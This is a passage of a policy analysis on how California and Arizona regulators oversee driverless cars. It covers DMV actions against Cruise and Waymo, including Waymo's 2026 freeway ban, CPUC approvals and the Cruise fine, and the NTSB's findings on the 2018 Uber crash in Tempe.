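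The staff seem to have counted the two famous cases, since their paper describes enforcement by the department against only Pony.ai and Cruise. Two is too low even on the paper's own facts if each permit is counted separately. The department suspended two Cruise permits in October 2023, and the paper mentions a second Pony.ai suspension, over its test drivers, which makes four actions in total.

Acosta's total would then include 13 others. He named only the Cruise and Pony.ai suspensions in his opening statement. The rest may include companies that let their insurance lapse or missed a filing, which would explain why few people noticed. A list giving the reason for each would show whether the department had often intervened over dangerous driving or mostly over paperwork.

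The staff also wrote that the department revoked both companies' permits, but the department called both actions suspensions. A suspended company can return once it satisfies the department, whereas a company with a revoked permit would normally have to start again.

Neither total includes Cruise's fleet cut, because the cut was voluntary. An agency that gets most of its results through negotiation can look inactive in a count of formal orders, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it really is inactive.

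### Restrictions and information requests

The rules that took effect on April 28, 2026 gave the department formal power to impose the kinds of restrictions it had negotiated with Cruise. It can limit how many cars a company runs each day in a given area, as well as where, on what types of road, in what weather and at what hours they drive. It can also require a test driver or support staff on board under certain conditions. The rules allow other restrictions too.

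These powers let the department fit the penalty to the fault. If cars get stuck near fire stations, it can keep them away from those streets. If the software misjudges pedestrians at night, it can let the company operate only during the day. But a narrow restriction requires a better diagnosis than a full suspension, which is safe even when the department has the cause wrong. To ban cars from freeways and leave them on city streets, the department has to believe that the fault is confined to freeways, or at least that it is much more dangerous there.

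A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but department staff must still decide whether the data show that the problem is resolved.

The department also gained a formal process for requesting information. Acosta testified that it can ask for the root cause of an incident and what the company has done about it, and a company that ignores a preliminary request risks action against its permit. In October 2023, this process would have produced a written question and answer instead of a video meeting that the two sides later described differently, so a misleading answer would have been easier to prove. But the department would have had to know what to ask, and it did not yet know that the car had moved again.

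Acosta told legislators that when police report a traffic violation, DMV staff first consider whether there is an "imminent hazard" that calls for immediate action.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own chronology, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked closures.

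On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. To avoid a slow vehicle, for example, a car might move into a lane that was empty because workers had closed it. Better cone detection would help with the first fault but might not help with the second.

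The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo then announced that it was taking its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). On June 1 the company's Safety Board asked for more information, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet.

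The legislative hearing was also on June 8. Laurie Davies, the committee's vice chair, asked about the safety of road crews on freeways. Acosta replied that automated vehicles "absolutely have to adhere" to the rules of the road, including in construction zones. He did not mention the seven cars that had failed to do so three weeks earlier.

Waymo installed new software between June 16 and June 29. The update was meant to help cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. Some of its cars returned to freeways on June 25. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways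 again* (2026).

### Who decided that the first fix was good enough

Waymo appears to have restricted itself in 2026. Its committees imposed the restrictions, chose the recall and set the conditions for the cars' return, and its chronology includes no approval by the department. In a later statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), department spokesman Jonathan Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents but did not say who had imposed them. The department had held its new powers for less than three weeks when the seven cars entered the closure. It may have questioned Waymo privately, but there is no public sign that it issued an order in May or reviewed the new software before the cars returned.

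There is little published evidence that the fix works. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo said only that the remedy would "enhance" its cars' performance in and around construction zones. The July version explained what had changed. Neither version gave test results, the number of closures the new software had handled correctly, or the standard it had to meet before passengers could ride on freeways again. Waymo's engineers presumably had such figures, and state officials may have seen some of them.

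There is a reasonable case for leaving the first decision to the company. Waymo restricted its cars within a day, faster than an agency could have investigated. It owned every affected vehicle, so it could update the whole fleet in two weeks without waiting for owners to visit a garage. It also gave up business for about two months before it had to. But the same people wrote the fix, tested it and decided that it had passed, while the company lost money every week they waited.

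On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers on Highway 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

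The department responded on November 11 by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped public freeway rides in its other markets. The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect.

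Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week across the country. It also continued freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In 2023 the department had no formal way to draw such distinctions.

The department also acted faster, taking five days after the traffic break compared with 22 days after the Cruise crash. Its finer powers probably helped, because officials hesitate less over a penalty that leaves most of a business running. But highway patrol officers also saw the traffic break and a video of it circulated widely, so the department did not need Waymo to tell it what had happened. It also already knew about the May incidents. If the only record of the November incidents had been inside Waymo's cars, the department might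 have been as slow as it was with Cruise.

Human drivers usually misread a closure independently of one another, but Waymo's cars run closely related software, so when one misreads a line of cones, the next may do the same, as seven did in one day and three did in another. This makes the fault more dangerous to a road crew, but the three cars near Burlingame may amount to one software failure rather than three. Counting cars would therefore give a different failure rate from counting closures.

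### What would count as effective corrective action

The restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are built for, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This time the department will decide whether the evidence is good enough. Potter reported on November 18 that the department had given no timeline, and there has been no public report since then that the order was lifted.

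The department has not published a number Waymo must reach or a test it must pass. Read literally, "other situations" could cover almost everything that happens on a freeway. This lets staff ask about problems nobody has thought of yet. But Waymo cannot know in advance when it has done enough, and the public will have trouble judging whether the department asked for too little.

A period without incidents would be weak evidence that a fix had worked. Some of Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for 133 days when the three cars entered the Burlingame closure. If the department had required three months without incidents after the first fix, and had learned of no other incursion, Waymo would have passed.

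Counting closures would be better. The calculation for crash-free miles works here too. If the software handles n different closures without a mistake, and the outcomes are independent, the highest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. These would have to be different closures, because ten cars passing the same cones with the same software provide little more evidence than one. Even this might not satisfy the department, because at a failure rate of one in a thousand, a fleet that met 500 closures a week would still enter one about every two weeks.

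Waymo could collect many of these encounters with a specialist at the wheel, which the order allows. But if the specialist takes over before the software has finished responding, someone has to decide whether the car would have stayed out of the closed lane. Simulation can supply thousands more, but the department would need to know how closely the simulated cones, signs and workers match real ones. Waymo could also run the new software on the sensor recordings from May and November. Passing that test is a good minimum requirement, because a fix that fails on the incidents that prompted it is inadequate. Passing wouldn't prove that the fix is adequate, though, since engineers may have tuned the software to those recordings.

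The department could also set some tests itself. With help from the highway patrol and the state's road crews, it could lay out closures on a test track, vary the signs and the spacing of the cones, and have patrol cars run a traffic break in front of a Waymo car. If Waymo had not seen the course in advance, the tests could reveal that the fault is still there, without staff having to read the code. AAMVA, the motor vehicle administrators' association, is right that a fixed course cannot show that software drives safely in general, but here the department would be checking for a known fault.

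## California's utilities commission and robotaxi passenger service

A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars in California needs both a deployment permit from the state's motor vehicle department and authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates power and water companies. The commission has this role because it licenses charter-party carriers, such as limousine companies. State law, with some exclusions, defines a charter-party carrier as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation, whether or not the vehicle has a driver.

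The motor vehicle department decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers in them. The commission formally has broad access to information. Its staff can inspect a carrier's books, records and correspondence, according to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft that Commissioner Matthew Baker published in September.

Some of the older carrier rules fit driverless cars badly. Charter-party vehicles need a 19-point inspection, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to ask for an exemption from checks on equipment its purpose-built car lacks, such as windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer. Staff had to reconsider pilot exemptions every year, although nobody had contested one. Baker's draft would end most of this work.

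### Free rides and paid rides

The commission first allowed passenger service as a pilot, in its *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018). Companies could carry passengers with or without a safety driver but could not charge fares. They also had to attest that their vehicles had operated on California roads for 30 days, so that the fleet had some local experience before carrying passengers.

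CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) allowed companies to charge fares for robotaxi rides. To sell driverless rides, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, insurance and a passenger safety plan. In the plan, the company must explain how riders will find the right car and reach the company during a trip, and what it will do if someone outside the car is hostile. If strangers share rides, the plan must also cover assault and harassment. All of these measures must work for passengers with disabilities.

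The plan mostly covers the tasks a human driver would have handled besides driving. The commission left driving itself to the motor vehicle department. San Francisco's airport had raised concerns about terrorism and whether the cars could interpret hand signals. In a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *Robotaxis Can Now Collect Cash Money From Passengers In California* (2020), the commission called these concerns serious but wrote that "the DMV should address those issues".

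Cities asked for the power to approve robotaxi service on their own streets. According to Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020), the commission refused because it feared "a patchwork of local regulations". The federal transportation secretary now makes the same argument against state laws like California's.

The 2020 decision also required companies to report the miles their cars drove empty, how many were electric, and how they charged. These figures are useful for studying congestion and emissions but are little help in judging how well the cars drive.

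### Approval by advice letter

The commission handles applications through advice letters, a procedure modelled on the one it uses for utilities. A company's first request to sell driverless rides is a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. Later significant changes to how the company carries out its safety plan need only a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve without a commissioners' vote.

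Staff may decide a Tier 2 letter only when they "need only determine as a technical matter" whether the request fits what the commission has already authorized. Anyone can protest within 20 days. A protest can argue, for example, that the filing contains material errors or breaks a commission order, but it cannot reopen a policy the commission has settled.

Staff can also suspend an advice letter to gain time for review. Such suspensions are routine and do not affect the company's existing service, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

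Waymo's four filings show how much the review time varies. The dates come from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Filed | Request | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2022 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | August 10, 2023, by commissioners | 241 |
| January 19, 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | March 1, 2024, by staff | 42 |
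| March 26, 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | May 19, 2025, by staff | 54 |
| January 28, 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | August 14, 2026, by staff | 198 |

Opponents of the 2024 expansion asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval, and the commissioners upheld it that June.

### The votes of August 2023

Cruise received its driverless permit before Waymo. Under CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), Cruise could sell rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It then asked to expand, and the commission considered that request together with Waymo's first application.

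In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request, citing 9-1-1 calls about blocked lanes and erratic driving. Cars had obstructed traffic for minutes to hours. According to the letter, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes, many of the failures were on downtown streets, transit routes and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes occur. The authority thought the reports covered only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

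By August 7, driverless cars had impeded emergency crews more than 50 times, according to the city. Some cars had driven over fire hoses or interfered with active emergency scenes. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma led a meeting on the problem that afternoon, and the CPUC's *Status Conference* (2023) records it.

Three days later, after more than seven hours of public comment, the commission approved both requests by 3 votes to 1. Both companies could now charge for rides at any hour, and the city complained that Cruise also faced no limit on its service area or fleet size. Shiroma, who had drafted the 2020 decision whose criteria the majority was applying, cast the only vote against.

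The majority's formal reason was that the companies had met those criteria. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) found that Cruise had satisfied the 2020 requirements, and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) found Waymo's application and safety plan complete. But the criteria did not cover how often cars got in the way of fire engines or drove over hoses, so a company could meet all of them regardless of its record on either.

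Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted yes, had been a managing counsel for Cruise and had declined to recuse himself. He acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the technology could make roads safer, according to SFist's *State Commission Votes to Approve Autonomous Taxi Expansion in San Francisco* (2023). The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the commission wrote that it remained concerned about "potential risks, known and unknown".

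Reynolds was right that the data were missing. Without knowing how many emergency scenes the cars passed safely, nobody could convert the count of more than 50 incidents into a rate or compare it with the rate for human drivers, who also obstruct fire engines. But the companies presumably had logs of every stop, and the commission, as their regulator, could have required those logs and postponed the vote until it had read them.

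While the two requests were pending, the commission opened a process to develop new reports that would provide better data. CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling on Development of New Data Reporting Requirements* describes the process. The commission adopted the new requirements in November 2024, 15 months after the vote.

The commission wrote the published criteria itself in 2020, before any driverless company sold rides in San Francisco, and could have changed them. There is still a fair argument for approving a company that meets the criteria, since applicants need to know what an agency will ask of them. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, complained that the draft resolution cited the motor vehicle department's approvals and implied that the commission lacked power over driving hazards.

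Six days after the vote, San Francisco filed a motion asking the commission to put the Cruise approval on hold. The motor vehicle department negotiated the cut in Cruise's fleet within days of the vote. The commission's approval of Waymo has since survived a legal challenge.

State legislators eventually dealt with some of the city's complaints. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and let those officials send a message telling a company's cars to avoid an area. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that companies would face fines if their cars blocked emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. That limit is specific, though shorter delays can also do serious harm at a fire.

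### The penalty on Cruise

When the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits after the October 2023 crash, Cruise also lost the commission's authorization, because the 2020 decision makes that authorization conditional on the department's permits. The commission then pursued Cruise separately over what the company had told it.

On December 1, 2023, Shiroma and an administrative law judge ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty. They accused the company of giving the commission incomplete information about the crash and making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. They set a hearing for February 6.

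In January, Cruise asked for mediation, offered settlement terms, and sought to postpone the case. The judge rejected the mediation request because Cruise was the only party to that part of the proceeding and would be "negotiating against and with itself".

The commission approved Cruise's March settlement on June 20, 2024, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). Cruise paid $112,500, or $7,500 a day for 15 days. The commission described this as the maximum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*, in The Drive, mentions an earlier figure of $5,000 a day, which would have come to $75,000. Cruise also agreed to send the commission reports on collisions, modelled on the motor vehicle department's.

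The 15 days suggest that the two agencies were not sharing what they knew. The Drive describes them as days on which Cruise withheld the crash video. If they were consecutive, they lasted until at least October 16, even counting from the day of the crash. The motor vehicle department received the full video on October 13, so it apparently had the footage for several days while the commission did not.

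The $112,500 fine was small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and less than a senior transportation engineer at the state earns in a year. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* reports that federal regulators later imposed a $1.5 million penalty, about 13 times as much, over Cruise's reports on the same crash. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation. The report by the law firm Cruise had hired therefore remained one of the main public accounts of how the company dealt with its regulators.

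### Waymo's filing for San Diego and Sacramento

The commission's staff faced a similar question about road safety in 2026. In November 2025 the motor vehicle department had approved Waymo's Ojai vehicle and the company's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. Waymo filed its updated passenger safety plan with the commission on January 28, 2026. Approval would let Waymo sell rides in areas including Sacramento and San Diego.

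The commission received two protests and 29 supportive responses, including ones from the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System warned that stalled cars could block streets or its trolley tracks, citing the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo's cars stopped in traffic. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Its taxicab advisory committee raised similar concerns about jobs and small businesses.

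Staff set aside both protests. They wrote that local control and the effect on taxis were policy matters for a rulemaking, and that a car's ability to drive safely on public roads was "within the purview of the DMV". Waymo had argued that neither group disputed that its safety plan was adequate.

This was probably the correct reading of the advice-letter rules, but it left no one to review the issue of the trolley tracks. The motor vehicle department had approved the expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the power cut. The commission's staff decided almost eight months after the power cut, but they treated driving safety as the department's responsibility. Unless the department reconsidered its approval privately, neither agency considered what the power cut meant for San Diego before Waymo got permission to sell rides there.

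Road safety and passenger safety also overlap more than the division of work implies. A robotaxi that stops on trolley tracks with someone inside puts a passenger at risk, and the commission's safety plan is meant to minimize risks to passengers.

Staff asked about some of this on May 1, 93 days after the filing. They asked Waymo how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders when its operations broke down. The power cut may well have prompted the second question. Waymo answered two weeks later, describing its age checks, in-car detection of children, incident response teams and messages to riders.

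Staff found the answer "responsive" and the plan "complete relative to the requirements", but neither phrase means that the measures work. The published disposition includes no figures that would help a reviewer judge that, such as how many unaccompanied children the cars had detected and missed, or how long riders had waited for help on the night of the power cut. It also does not mention the seven Waymo cars that drove into a freeway construction zone three days after the company's answer.

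*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials again called for local control in November 2026, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station and the state's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways.

### Staff, trip data and the current rulemaking

The staff who approved Waymo's filing work in the commission's Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division, in a branch that licenses transport companies. The commission does not appear to have published how many of them work on automated vehicles, their qualifications, or the programme's cost. Reviewing passenger safety plans probably requires more experience in consumer protection than in engineering.

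In August 2025, the CPUC opened a rulemaking on automated passenger service and, the same day, closed the one it had used since 2012, which also covered ridesharing and other passenger carriers (CPUC, 2025). The new rulemaking also addresses partnerships between robotaxi companies and other carriers, and privately owned automated cars that carry passengers.

Companies and local governments disagree about how much information the public should see. Tesla argued that the commission should not require companies to publish a car's operational design domain, because it can contain trade secrets. Waymo was willing to tell staff about changes during a pilot if staff kept the information confidential. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Santa Monica wanted wider disclosure. Baker's draft would make public each service's map, hours, road types, weather limits and speeds, but not the technical information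 behind them.

That distinction seems reasonable. A rider or a rival could learn most of these facts by watching the cars, and the motor vehicle department already posts much of the same information for driverless permits. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold technical data on how a car detects fog than to withhold a statement that it does not operate in fog.

Trip data are harder to make public because they could reveal a company's business and its customers' movements. Los Angeles's transport department, a union and a taxi drivers' group asked for separate figures on airport trips. Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla replied that existing reports covered those trips. The union and the taxi drivers also wanted the figures made public. Totals for each airport would show congestion without exposing individual passengers' journeys.

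Baker's draft would have let companies in the driverless pilot serve airports once the airport agreed and commission staff confirmed that their paperwork was complete. In early December 2026, the commission voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports and dropped its own approval step, according to *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026). Airports must still consent, which gives them a veto that the commission has denied to cities since 2020. Rules on children riding alone are still to come.

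### When a second reviewer helps

A second agency is most useful when it checks something the first one does not. Suppose, for illustration, that two agencies would each catch 60% of dangerous faults. If they review the cars independently, they both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second agency instead accepts the first one's permit as proof that the cars drive safely, the two together still miss 40%, and the second approval delays the company without making the driving any safer.

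California has mostly chosen the second arrangement for driving safety. After the 2023 vote, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record* that the commission had "passed the buck to the DMV". That is harsh, since state law makes the department responsible for road safety. If the commission judged the same software, the two agencies might also contradict each other, and the commission has shown no sign of having the engineers for that work.

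The bigger problem was that the commission collected data about paid rides but left driving safety to the motor vehicle department, which could not require reports on those rides until 2026. The gap in the department's crash reporting began just when a company could start selling rides under the commission's authority.

The commission does some things that the department does not. It asks about harassment, lost riders and unaccompanied children, which have little to do with how the vehicle drives. It publishes protests and answers them in writing, so outsiders can see which objections staff refused to consider and why. It could also fine Cruise when the department's formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit.

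Both agencies will help decide when a suspended company can return. The 2018 decision required the commission to determine for itself that a company could safely resume its pilot. The 2020 decision requires only that a deployment permit stay suspended until the motor vehicle department restores its own permit. Baker's draft would require the company to show commission staff that it had resolved the problem that led to the suspension. If the problem was in the driving software, a staff without engineers would have little to rely on except the department's decision.

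An easier improvement is also possible. When commission staff set aside a protest as a road-safety matter, they could forward it to the motor vehicle department, which would answer it in writing before the new service starts. San Diego's transit agency would then have received a reply about its trolley tracks.

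## Arizona and the 2018 Uber crash: oversight without a permit office

To sell driverless rides in California, a company needs approval from two state agencies. Arizona had no permit for testing automated cars in 2016, and companies only had to register them like any other car. Governor Doug Ducey had invited the tests by executive order in 2015. In March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber held a California testing permit at the time, so requiring one in Arizona might not have prevented her death.

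### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. California's motor vehicle department told the company the same day that the service was illegal. Twenty other companies already had the permit, according to the department's letter, reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016).

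Anthony Levandowski, Uber's head of self-driving technology, replied that the company did not need a permit. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars needed constant monitoring. *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit. The comparison had some merit, since a person had to supervise both. But California's testing rules at the time required a person in the driver's seat of every test car, so on Uber's reading those rules would have covered almost none of the cars then in testing.

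Neri and Tigno (2016), two lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. Meanwhile, witnesses saw Uber's cars run red lights, and a cycling group complained that the cars turned right across bike lanes. On December 21, the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, according to *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016). The department could do this without judging the software because the fault was in the registration paperwork. KQED reported that the department also offered to speed up a permit application.

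Uber moved the cars to Arizona instead. The permit cost $150, according to Fortune (2017), so the fee is unlikely to have been the obstacle. A company without a permit could keep crashes and takeovers by test drivers private, but Thanawala pointed out that permit holders had to report every one and that the public could read the reports.

The day after the revocations, the Arizona Department of Transportation welcomed the move. Its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that there were "no special permits or licensing required" and expressed hope that more companies would come.

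### Who was responsible in Arizona

In 2015, Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing of automated vehicles. His order let the transportation department, which includes the motor vehicle division, add any rules needed for that purpose, according to a summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The governor's office later said the order required an operator behind the wheel of every car, but federal investigators read it as also allowing an empty car if someone outside could direct it. The difference did not matter for Uber, which always had an operator in the car.

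According to 12News, companies did not have to report on their test drives, safety or performance. CBS News reported that neither Uber nor the state had a legal duty to tell the public about the tests.

The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, with members from the transportation, public safety and insurance departments, the governor's office and the University of Arizona. Despite its name, the committee's main job was to promote self-driving vehicles. Kevin Biesty, a member and the transportation department's deputy director for policy, said the committee was looking for ways to advance the technology and remove regulation that could get in the way, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*.

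The committee first met in August 2016, for 42 minutes, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office*. It met again that October, but nobody took minutes, and it had held no more formal meetings by the time ABC15 reported on it after the crash. 12News counted only the first meeting. The transportation department said members had kept talking informally. The governor's office said the committee had fulfilled its purpose by reviewing the governor's order and the federal guidelines.

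That defence is reasonable, because under the order the committee's job was to advise on advancing the tests, not to inspect them. But this left nobody in state government responsible for checking how Uber ran its tests. By March 2018 the company had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber Volvo hit her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes both the software and the company in unusual detail.

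The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that the operator could take over or a false alarm could clear. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the system was not built to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

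The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had removed two other safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's, and in autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

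### What the NTSB found about state oversight

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

Ducey had signed a new order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required a written statement of compliance from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had operators, so the company filed nothing. Companies that had to file could wait up to 60 days after they began testing, and the department had no process for checking whether the statement was true.

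Arizona could still stop a company from testing. On March 26, eight days after the crash, Ducey told the department to suspend Uber's testing, although Uber had stopped its tests a week earlier. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, but Arizona officials did not depend on the company to learn that someone had been hurt. The suspension applied only to Uber, and in November 2019 the NTSB wrote that other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

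The NTSB compared Arizona with California and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and state officials said the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 miles per hour must put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for one. The state asked each company for more documents or explanation before approving its application, so staff were evidently reading what companies submitted.

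The NTSB wrote that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules made testing safer, and that the two states' approaches were not necessarily the best.

In letters that December, NTSB (2019) recommended that Arizona require companies to explain in an application how they will manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. The NTSB asked AAMVA, the motor vehicle administrators' association, to encourage every state to do the same. It also asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

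### What Arizona requires now

In 2021 Arizona's legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into law. According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, a company must submit two documents to run driverless cars. The first is a plan for how police should interact with the cars. In the second, the company acknowledges that the cars comply with federal standards, will reach a safe state if the driving system fails, can obey traffic law, and meet the state's registration and insurance requirements. The company also accepts that it may receive the ticket if a car breaks traffic law.

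This is self-certification, and the list includes neither the risk plan nor the expert review that the NTSB recommended. If a company does not file the documents, the department can immediately order it to stop. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the 2021 bill also describes how the department can suspend a vehicle's registration. The department gathers evidence, requests information from the owner, gives notice and holds a hearing, and the owner can then go to court. This process gives officials a formal way to ask questions, but only once they have a reason to consider a suspension.

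Robotaxi companies must also follow the state's ride-hailing rules, none of which concerns how well the car drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025) lists four requirements: registering the business, putting the vehicles on file with the department, showing the licence plate and fees in the app, and carrying extra insurance.

Abruzzo was the motor vehicle division's stakeholder relations manager, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* lists a person with that title as the department's contact. Neither source gives the number of staff who work on automated vehicles or what the work costs. Abruzzo called data metrics "vital" and said the state might still put reporting requirements into law. The two documents Arizona requires would not have alerted the state when Waymo's cars drove into construction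 zones in Phoenix in April 2026.

### Would a permit have prevented the crash?

California's permit requirement probably would not have prevented the crash. Uber gave in and obtained a permit in March 2017, initially for two Volvos and 48 backup drivers, according to KTVU's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018) reported that Uber tested about 20 self-driving cars in the state over the next year.

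Uber's Tempe operation would probably have met California's requirements too. Its operators trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

A mileage requirement would not have helped either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If those trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they totaled about 560,000 miles, over ten times the mileage California now requires before a company can test without a driver.

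The application review that the NTSB recommended would have had a better chance. An official could have asked how many people would be in the car, as Pennsylvania later did, and objected to a lone operator on a 45-mile-per-hour road. But Uber removed the second operator about six months after it received its California permit, so a review at the start would have covered a crew of two. Arizona would also have needed to require Uber to report the change.

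An official could also have asked which of the Volvo's safety systems Uber had turned off. Uber could plausibly have cited radar interference, but the next question would have been whether its own system could do everything Volvo's could, and it could not. The interference was fixable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and ran both systems together. An official who asked for Uber's safety plan would have learned that the company had no formal plan and no safety division.

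The distracted operator would have been harder to detect from paperwork. Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at the driver's seat, which would have looked good in an application, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them. A reviewer who asked for those records would have known the problem was common. An inspector who watched a random sample of the video might have caught this operator if she had used her phone on earlier trips. The operator had driven the route 73 times and spent about a third of the final trip looking down.

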